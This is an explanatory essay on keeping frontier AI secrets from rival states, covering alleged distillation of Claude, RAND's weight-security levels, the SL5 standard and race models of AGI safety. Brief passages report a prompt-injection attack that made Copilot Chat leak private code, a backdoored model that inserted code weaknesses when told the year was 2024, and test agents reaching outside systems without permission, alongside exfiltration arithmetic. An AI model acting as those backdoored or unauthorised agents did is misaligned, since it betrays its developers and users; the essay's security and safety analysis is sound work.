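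Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes two methods besides copying answers. Some of the companies it accuses used Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. DeepSeek allegedly also used Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria.

The most valuable text for training a student model is often the reasoning another model produces before its answer, because it shows how to reach that answer. AI companies therefore hide this reasoning or show only a summary. Anthropic says that several competitors found ways to extract some of Claude's hidden reasoning, and that it has since changed Claude to make extraction harder and the results less useful.

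A rival cannot get many of a developer's secrets through distillation. The teacher's answers do not contain its weights, its training code or the designs of the computers it runs on. They are also useful only to a student that has already learned language and general knowledge in a first stage of training on trillions of tokens. American agencies accuse Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, so distillation must mostly affect the later stages, which shape how a model reasons, writes code and uses tools. The student's developer still has to pay for the first stage and find the chips for it. Anthropic says that distilling on this scale also requires advanced chips.

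Competitors also cannot distil a model until they have access to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is available to the general public. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during an alleged distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, but it could not have begun distilling that model before the release.

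A rival that distills a model, training its own on the original's answers, may not reproduce the original's safeguards. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards are lost this way. It also says that in its own research, distilled models gained dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers contained little on those subjects. This is plausible, since better general reasoning helps with most tasks, but Anthropic didn't report how large the effect was.

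### The accusations

Most of the numbers on distillation come from Anthropic, which says it is a victim. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the three companies used proxy services, which resell access to American models through large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

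In a letter dated 10 June to two senators, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company, of a larger campaign to extract Claude's capabilities. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports more than 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* quotes the letter, in which Anthropic calls the campaign "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date".

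In a September 2026 report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies and raised the figure for Alibaba to 151 million. The table lists all of its published counts. These counts are allegations, and they cover periods too different to rank the companies fairly.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Date of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
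| Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | September 2026 |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | September 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | September 2026 |
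| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | September 2026 |

The September report gives no totals for the other two companies. It says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own proxy service behind a shell company, apparently to harvest its customers' exchanges.

The two figures for Alibaba overlap, so they should not be added. They do suggest that exposing the campaign did not stop it. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, when the period in its letter ended. But Anthropic may instead have later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. It says that when it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

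The number of exchanges is a crude measure of copying, because an exchange can be a one-line question or a long piece of programming, and not all of them were for training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as Kimi's. It did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the replies to train on.

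The relaying also leaked secrets in the other direction. One customer, who Anthropic thinks probably worked with the Chinese military, thought he was using Kimi when he asked for an analysis of surveillance records of a particular person. The records went to Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic says that requests relayed by DeepSeek also exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

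It can be hard to tell who is behind an account. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out that professors, students, programmers and small resellers in China also pay for the proxy services. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it had linked to Alibaba were carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic still says it has high confidence in its attributions. In February it cited internet addresses, technical details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and, for some accounts, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity.

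Other American companies and the US government have made similar claims. OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Google reported an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo in April accusing groups based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns".

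In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on the subject. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say DeepSeek has run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024. They believe the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the companies' activities, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

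The agencies also call distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI, as quoted in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). They dispute DeepSeek's claim that it trained a model for about $5.6 million, because the figure leaves out the cost of data from distillation. That data may not have cost much, but the figure certainly leaves out the far greater sum that American companies had spent on training the teacher models.

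The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the June letter, according to Euronext, or on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). None of the six companies in the advisory replied to requests for comment. But the Chinese embassy called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*, and in September a spokesman described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

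Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, gave a fuller reply. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, quotes him as saying that distillation is a common technique across the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". He is right that the technique is common, but this does not answer the charge that companies used fake accounts and broke the terms of service. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime as well.

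Music publishers are suing Anthropic itself for copying song lyrics to train Claude, which the company defends as fair use. Fortune (2026) examined where the line falls between theft and standard industry practice. The lawsuits may weaken Anthropic's moral case, but they don't affect whether its account of the traffic is accurate.

Anthropic's interests are a better reason for caution. It supports export controls on chips, and it has used the campaigns to argue for them and to ask Congress to penalise the companies responsible. Outsiders cannot check its account records. Anthropic says it shared its evidence with the authorities, so the government's advisory is less independent than it looks. Still, several competing companies have made similar, detailed accusations, and the accused have not offered another explanation for the traffic. Chinese companies have probably trained on the outputs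 of American models on a large scale.

How much Chinese companies gained from distillation is much less certain. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in written testimony that it lets them build near-frontier models "without costly innovation". Anthropic says the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on distillation, and that its own experiments achieved a significant improvement with fewer exchanges than the companies collected. But Transformer, which favours tighter controls on chips, concedes that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

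### How far behind are the followers?

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the gap on hacking and other cyber tasks was four to seven months.

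On these figures, a thief who steals the weights of a model already on sale gains at most about four months, because an equally good model should be free to download by then. That is worth having for a few urgent uses, but most companies would find it simpler to wait. An unreleased model is a better target. If the owner keeps it private for six months before selling it, someone who copies it on the day it is finished gains about ten months.

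However, the gaps measure performance on tests, and a developer that trains with those tests in mind can score well with a model that is less reliable in ordinary use. They do not measure how many copies of a model a rival can run, which is where Liang's shortage would hurt most. Nor do they compare the United States with China, since American companies also release open-weight models and a Chinese company may keep its best model private.

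They are also weak evidence of how long a rival would need to take the lead. Following a few months behind is easier than going first, because the follower knows what is possible and may have a model to copy. If the leading company stopped releasing models, its closest followers would have to make advances on their own, and might turn out to be much more than four months behind.

Most importantly, the researchers measured the gap in a world where companies publish, staff move and anyone with an account can query most of the best models, so a short gap doesn't show that secrecy is pointless. The restricted Mythos models may provide a test. Anthropic told the senators that distillation could help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. If open-weight models match it about as quickly as they matched models that anyone could use, and do so before Anthropic sells anything comparable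 to the public, distillation cannot have been the main reason they caught up. If they take much longer, restricting access will have protected Anthropic's lead and made the weights more worth stealing.

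## What would it take to keep AI secrets from a hostile state?

A state that badly wants another country's AI might put a thousand people and a billion dollars into a single theft, using hackers, recruited employees and burglars together. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with about 30 specialists, places such an attacker in the highest of five classes and sets out a matching level of security for each class. Later work on the subject mostly uses its terms.

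### Five levels of security

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the attack | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, basic encryption of the weights, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
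| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million, or one insider | Access to weights only through software that resists copying; sweeps for hidden devices; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data; tests of employees' integrity; four layers |
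| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight layers |

RAND lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the 38 are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states, so a company that has only dealt with criminals may have no defence against those eight.

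RAND's security levels first account for insiders at level 3, because their access makes up for their lack of money and skill. Linwei Ding, for example, took Google's designs with a note-taking app. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

Yudkowsky's grades for operational security fit this scale fairly well. His "adequate" project, which a major government could steal from undetected only with a non-routine effort, is at roughly level 4. His "excellent" grade, with military-grade protection, is close to level 5.

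At level 5, the company keeps its weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. Even people allowed into the room cannot carry large amounts of data out of it. The company makes its own software and hardware or gets them from extremely reliable sources. It also protects its executives and the staff who handle sensitive material. Engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated system, even for an urgent repair.

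RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. It thought that standard products and methods could not defend any system connected to the internet against a determined and capable state, which is a problem for companies that make their money by selling access over the internet. RAND was cautious even in defining the level, writing that a level 4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers but that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers.

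The specialists agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or impractical.

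A project needs many layers of security because a state can get through some of them. If an attacker had an even chance of defeating each layer, one attack in four would get through two layers, but only one in 256 would get through eight. These odds apply only if the layers fail independently, but an administrator who manages five of them, as Snowden managed computers at the NSA, may be able to get through all five with one password.

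A state can also keep trying. The leading states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year. If attempts are independent, a defence that stops 95 per cent of them has a 40 per cent chance of failing at least once in ten attempts.

### Slowing down the copying

Weights have one great advantage for the defender, which is their size. The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. At 1 gigabit per second, copying it takes

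8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 93 days. A page of text with 3,000 characters is only 24,000 bits, and it would cross the slower connection in about a fortieth of a second.

A limit on outgoing data can extend the theft of model weights from an evening to three months, but it does not protect an idea that fits on a page. RAND recommends building the limit into the hardware at security level 4 and above, so that an intruder who controls the software cannot remove it.

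A three-month delay helps only if someone detects the theft before it finishes. Ding uploaded files for almost a year before Google noticed. A thief could also cut the time from 93 days to 46 by compressing the weights to 4 bits each, usually with a small loss of quality. And the transfer limit has to apply to the company as a whole. If 1,000 servers each hold a copy of the model and can each send 1 megabit per second, an intruder who controls all of them can take a different thousandth from each and have the whole model in 2.2 hours.

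A research team could work comfortably within a limit of 1 megabit per second, but a product with millions of customers could not. A token is about four characters, or 32 bits, so the limit allows roughly 31,000 tokens of ordinary output each second, enough for about 600 people at once if each receives 50 tokens a second. The limit is therefore most practical before release, when a stolen copy is also worth most to a rival.

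RAND's specialists had a heated debate about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have been picturing different systems, since a limit that suits an unreleased model on an isolated network would cripple a public service.

A slow connection also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, since a one-terabyte disk fits in a pocket. So the company has to search people as well.

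### Writing a standard for level 5

RAND described level 5 without saying exactly how to build it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people are working on a technical plan and a standard for it. They include decision-makers from AI companies, national security leaders, chip suppliers and data-centre operators.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), published in March and updated in June, has 43 requirements that extend a US government catalogue of security controls. This first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to prepare. Its target for reaching level 5 is 2028 or 2029.

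One of the standard's main ideas is a physical version of the rate limit. Its *Security Architecture* places the weights in an enclave within a single facility and caps the data that can cross the boundary, so that the weights stay inside even if every other measure fails. Staff who need to move more data than the cap allows must carry it on encrypted disks. Links between facilities pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw or hidden back door in one does not expose the traffic.

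*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies cannot do all this without the government. They have no counterintelligence service to spot foreign agents among their staff, and they cannot provide the secure sites and physical isolation that level 5 needs on their own. They also lack the incentive, because each extra layer of security costs more than the last while much of the benefit goes to the public.

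The argument that companies may spend less on security than the public would want is persuasive. If open-weight models catch up with a product within about four months, a company may lose little when somebody steals it, even if the thief can do great harm with it in the meantime. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was also the lead author of the RAND report, therefore proposes a national effort to reach that level.

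Government help may be necessary for level 5, but it does not guarantee good security. The NSA and the CIA had the legal powers, the clearances and the counterintelligence officers, and still lost enormous archives to Snowden and Schulte.

### Protecting what people know

RAND's 2024 report dealt with protecting model weights and left out ideas such as training methods, partly because weights are easier to guard. Most people who use a model don't need its weights, so a company can let them query the model without giving them the file. But researchers have to know a training method to improve it.

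Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to ideas in July 2026, using a workshop and interviews. They list 44 methods of attack. Most also apply to weights, but six are new, including recruiting former employees, getting people to reveal secrets in friendly conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The specialists they consulted thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

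Eavesdropping also becomes a serious threat. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a microphone inside. The microphone needed no power supply because Soviet agents activated it with radio waves from outside, and the Americans did not find it until 1952. In 2014 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of a crisp packet and other ordinary objects that vibrated slightly as people talked.

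Screens on windows and soundproof rooms are fairly cheap defenses against these tricks, and some of the other measures also cost little. At level 4, a company can give different teams slightly different versions of a secret, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the team it came from. The company has to make sure that nobody wastes time on the false details. It can also make people in sensitive jobs take holidays, because a stand-in may notice something the usual employee has been hiding.

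The main defences are much more expensive, and most of the cost falls on hiring and on the speed of research.

**Vetting.** At level 5, only people with a security clearance, or an equivalent check, may learn the most sensitive ideas. In the United States this could exclude foreign citizens, who make up a large part of the AI workforce. Vetting also turns away loyal people. Suppose 1 in 1,000 applicants is a spy, and the checks catch 80 per cent of spies but wrongly reject 5 per cent of everyone else. Out of 3,000 applicants, the checks would stop 2.4 spies on average and reject about 150 loyal people. There would still be a 45 per cent chance that at least one spy got through.

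With only 100 applicants, that chance would be 2 per cent. Vetting therefore works much better for a small group than for a whole company, unless foreign agencies send more of their people to apply to the small group.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit secrets to small trusted groups, with stricter compartmentalisation at each level. At level 2, managers share sensitive research only with those who need it. At level 3, each compartment has a code name, a list of members and its own non-disclosure agreement. At level 4, each has separate encryption keys, so a spy in one cannot read another's files. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. That is stricter than Los Alamos, where Fuchs could attend meetings across the laboratory.

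AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and this kind of separation makes that harder. Nobody has measured how much it would slow an AI company, and Szilard's claim that it delayed the atomic bomb by eighteen months was a guess. But if it slowed research by 20 per cent, a project would fall almost five months behind its normal pace over two years. A stolen idea might save a rival about as much time. A project whose only aim is to stay ahead could then lose as much from the separation as it gained by preventing the theft.

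**Isolated networks.** At level 4, the most sensitive work runs on a network with no connection to the internet, in buildings without Wi-Fi, and staff leave their phones outside. At level 5, staff cannot do this work from home and may have to live on the site. AI development relies heavily on open-source software, so someone has to inspect each new package and carry it in. Many researchers could refuse these conditions and earn as much elsewhere. The scientists at Los Alamos accepted fences and censored mail partly because there was a war on, and at least four people there spied anyway.

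A company can make departing staff return their devices and remind them of their non-disclosure agreements. But former employees may not realise that something they know is a secret. A one-year non-compete agreement would go further by barring them from working for a competitor, but California, where several leading AI companies are based, does not enforce most non-competes.

Even a complete ban on job changes would have a limited effect. In the earlier example, a rival had three ways to learn an idea, and had to wait 5.5 months on average for the first of them. Without job changes, only publication and the rival's own research remain, and the average wait rises to

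1 ÷ (1/24 + 1/12) = 8 months

The company would gain two and a half months, and would probably find it harder to hire people who value the freedom to leave. A ban might also drive people abroad or discourage them from reporting wrongdoing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards.

The specialists at the workshop largely agreed on the size of these costs and accepted that the threat was real, but they disagreed about whether the ideas were worth the expense of protecting them. People from traditional cybersecurity also doubted the need for shielded rooms and acoustic protection, which most of the former intelligence staff considered essential against a state.

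### The company's own AI

AI systems make compartments harder to maintain. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may suggest one team's secret method to a programmer on another team who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could use hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal code and passwords from private projects.

At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban AI assistants that run on another company's computers. An AI company could comply more easily than most others, since it can run its own assistants. But it would have to give each compartment a separate assistant, or at least one that obeys the same access rules as the person using it.

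An attacker might also tamper with a model's training data so that the model copies secrets somewhere less secure when it encounters a certain phrase or date. Security staff at leading AI companies told the RAND researchers that they worry about this. Anthropic researchers showed that part of this is possible by training a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems without permission, so a project's insider threats now include its own models.

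### What the companies have promised

Leading AI companies publish policies that promise stronger security as their models become more dangerous. RAND noted in 2024 that these policies did not yet contain concrete plans for achieving that security.

Anthropic became more specific in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with what it called AI Safety Level 3 protections. It said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It aimed these protections mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2025 used RAND's levels to recommend how well developers should guard models with particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of the same year tied security to whether OpenAI rated a model's abilities "High" or "Critical". The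 companies made these commitments voluntarily and can rewrite them.

Outsiders have little to check a company's security claims against, because RAND did not write its levels as a formal standard. A company that says it has reached level 3 is giving its own opinion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI developers have probably reached the first two levels for protecting ideas, but they base this on normal industry practice rather than inspections.

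There is little direct evidence of how well AI developers protect their weights, and some of it is unflattering. In *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. A company that did this with its best model would fail level 2. The speaker did not name the companies or models, and some of the models may have been small experimental ones.

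Companies also have a good reason to withhold details of their defences, since a full description would help an attacker. RAND itself advises treating some details of the security system as sensitive from level 4 upwards. Published documents will therefore never settle whether the defences work. Independent testers would have to try to steal the weights and report whether they succeeded. The new standard's list of requirements should at least give them something to test.

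### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had called for most of these measures in *Lock Down the Labs* (June 2024). He thought that AI companies were treating security as an afterthought and that China would benefit. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important ideas, with hardly any background checks or compartmentalization, and that researchers gossiped about their work at parties in San Francisco.

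He thought protecting ideas was more urgent than protecting weights. The weights of 2024 models would soon be out of date, but he expected researchers to make the key discoveries for AGI within the next year or two, and a rival who stole those discoveries could use them in every later model. Weights would become critical once a model could automate AI research.

His remedy was close to what RAND now describes at level 5. He wanted data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in secure government-style facilities, undergo strict vetting and have less freedom to leave. The NSA would constantly test the defences. He did not believe private companies could manage this alone.

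Some of his argument has held up. RAND's later study of ideas supports his view that people and conversations are a major weakness, and the events at Google and OpenAI show that insiders can accomplish a lot with simple methods. The period in which he expected the decisive discoveries ended in mid-2026, but outsiders can't tell how many of them other countries stole.

He also seems to have expected too much from guarding the laboratories. Guards and isolated data centres would not have prevented the distillation alleged in 2026, because the companies were selling access to the models. And a rival as short of chips as DeepSeek could close only part of the gap with stolen ideas.

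His timetable has proved the hardest part to meet. He wanted the companies to start at once because secure buildings and trustworthy hardware take years to prepare, but the first version of the level 5 standard appeared almost two years later. Its target is 2028 or 2029, so a project that built AGI in 2027 would have to guard it with weaker security.

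## Does secrecy have to be complete to be worth requiring?

The objection from the Manhattan Project rests on three premises:

1. A safe AGI project needs closure.
2. Closure means that nothing important leaks to a major state.
3. No large project has ever managed that.

If all three are true, a safe AGI project needs something no large project has achieved, and critics conclude that the requirement is unrealistic.

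### Are the premises true?

The first premise holds only if there is a period when the system works, its owners cannot yet use it safely, and a thief would run it anyway. It is plausible that a thief would be this careless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks, notes that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to release models safely. The length of this period is much less certain.

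The second premise is stricter than Yudkowsky's own standard. His "adequate" grade for opsec only rules out silent theft by routine means, so a project could earn it and still lose its code to a determined state. But the critics are right that he expects leaks to be disastrous. He thinks the world would end if the code reached the public during the dangerous period. If it reached several governments or commercial spies, he sees an "extremely good chance" of the same result, because at least one would misjudge the danger and each would fear the others. If only the key ideas leaked, he expects a rival could build a dangerous AGI with a tenth of the labour.

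The third premise fits what is known about large programmes that a capable state wanted to penetrate. GCHQ and IBM kept their cryptographic ideas secret for years, but few people knew about them. However, the large programmes mostly lost ideas, designs and documents rather than finished products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of model-weight theft as of December 2025, though it warns that data centres may not withstand the strongest attackers.

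Even if all three premises were true, requiring secrecy would be pointless only if a leaky project were no better off than an open one.

### Buying time

Secrecy can be useful without being complete because it delays rivals. Let *L* be the lead a project would have if nothing leaked, *d* the part of the lead that leaks give away, and *S* the time the project needs for safety work before it can use its system. Closure is good enough if

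*L* − *d* ≥ *S*

The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own a little over four years later. If Holloway is right that the Soviet Union would have needed until 1951 or 1952 without its spies, *L* was roughly five and a half to seven and a half years, and *d* was about one and a half to three and a half. The spies therefore shortened the American lead by between a quarter and a half. If the bomb had needed a year of safety work after the first test, the Manhattan Project would still have finished that work three years before the Soviet test. If Gordin is right that the spies saved little or no time, *d* was close to zero, and the remaining lead was still four years.

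The AI figures are much less favorable. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, while Yudkowsky wants a lead of at least a year. A project with a four-month lead would fall about eight months short of that minimum even if it never leaked anything again and its rivals kept up their present pace.

More secrecy might slow those rivals, though. The measured gap already reflects whatever they learn from the leader, so it is closer to *L* − *d* than to *L*. To widen the gap from four months to twelve, secrecy would have to block sources that now save the followers at least eight months. Nobody has measured how much time those sources save. Secrecy would do least against a follower that relies little on ideas spreading from the leader, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long a lead lasts, finds that such a follower closes the gap faster.

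In a passage that Rob Bensinger quoted under the post, Yudkowsky guesses that, in the best case, the period when only a few actors have AGI will last between three months and two years. If safety takes at least a year, then at the lower end of that range the project runs out of time even if nothing leaks. Better security cannot fix that, because the lead itself is too short.

Closure can also shorten the lead or lengthen the safety work. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that a standard government background check can take months or years. A project four months ahead could lose its whole lead waiting for staff clearances. CronoDAS, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, worries that secrecy encourages groupthink, and that each person kept out is one fewer who might notice a stupid mistake. If that is right, closure increases *S* as well as reducing *d*.

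Calendar months may also be a poor measure of a lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly help build more capable ones. Systems built a few months apart could then differ greatly in ability. The AI might also speed up safety work, so even a short lead might be long enough.

### When one theft takes the whole lead

The argument that secrecy is useful because it delays rivals works well for ideas but badly for weights. Someone who stole a bomb from Los Alamos would have had only one, and the Americans would have noticed it was missing. A model's weights can be copied without limit, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original file is still there. A thief with enough chips to run the model has caught up, so *d* equals *L* and no time is left for safety work.

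A careless thief may even be ahead of the AGI project they stole from, because they can skip its year of safety work. The Soviet Union, by contrast, still had to make plutonium after stealing the bomb design. Yudkowsky's standard for secrecy is therefore much closer to all-or-nothing than the Manhattan Project's was.

Partial secrecy still has some value. A thief without enough chips would have to get more, which leaves the owner part of its lead, and the theft of last year's model does less harm. Near-perfect protection is needed only for the weights, and only from the time the system becomes dangerous until the safety work is done.

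Suppose a project finishes its system 18 months ahead of its rivals and needs 12 months for safety work. It can lose up to six months of its lead and still finish that work in time. Suppose also that there is an 80 per cent chance that its ideas leak, which would shorten the lead by four months, and a 10 per cent chance that somebody steals the weights, which would eliminate the lead. The project still has a 90 per cent chance of finishing in time, so even if a critic is right that it will almost certainly leak, it doesn't follow that it will fail. These numbers are invented, and 10 per cent may be too low if a leading state is trying to steal the weights.

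Shortening the safety work reduces both the lead the project needs and how long it must guard the weights. If the project has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the weights secure each year, its chance of keeping them secure through three years of safety work is only 73 per cent.

The example also assumes that leaked ideas save a rival fairly little time. *Against racing to AGI* notes that thefts short of the weights could still erase a substantial part of a project's lead. If a rival needed only a tenth of the labour, and had the same number of researchers, it could repeat five years of work in six months. The 18-month lead would shrink to six months, which is not enough. Yudkowsky offered the one-tenth figure as a guess, and it covers labour but not chips. For a company as short of chips as DeepSeek, the saving in time would probably be much smaller.

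### What a shrinking lead does to safety

So far *S* has been a fixed amount of work that the leader does if it has time. In practice, a leader with rivals close behind may choose to do less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of that choice.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so cutting safety helps a team win. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is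 as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of a good result. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

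The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the second team to overtake. If Δ is at least as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If spies halve the lead, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. If the leader then discovers the spying and enmity between the two sides rises to 0.75, the chance reaches 80 per cent. In this model, even a partial leak makes everybody less safe, but keeping part of the lead still lowers the chance of disaster.

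Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about capabilities can increase the danger. The table applies their formulas to a few cases.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
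| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A higher μ makes skill matter more than risk-taking, which lowers the danger. Adding teams usually raises the danger. Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in the model, but real companies know a good deal about their own abilities, so the last two columns matter more. In those columns, spying can raise or lower the danger. In the third row, for example, where enmity is moderate, the race is safer when everyone knows everything.

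*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models how states in a race respond to learning about each other's capabilities. They may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. In the model, public information about capabilities is safer than private information unless a small advantage makes victory much more likely. Yudkowsky expects that kind of race, because he thinks the first team to build a working AGI will decide the outcome. On his assumptions, spying would probably increase the risk even if it saved the spying team no time.

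Hiding progress can make it harder for rivals to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a result by Fudenberg and Koh that shows this for two firms with hidden capabilities, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust. A project can avoid some of these problems by telling its rivals how far it has got while keeping its methods secret.

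### When a close race is safer

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe question whether a bigger lead is always safer. In their model, two states learn about a risky technology over time, and at each step they can use it or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both.

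The danger comes from a state that is behind but not hopelessly so. A simplified version of its choice shows why. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. Losing costs it *e*, and a disaster costs it 1. If it gambles on what it has, it wins with probability *p*, causes a disaster with probability *q*, and otherwise loses anyway. Gambling is the better choice when

*q* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*e* < *e*, which simplifies to *e*(*p* + *q*) > *q*

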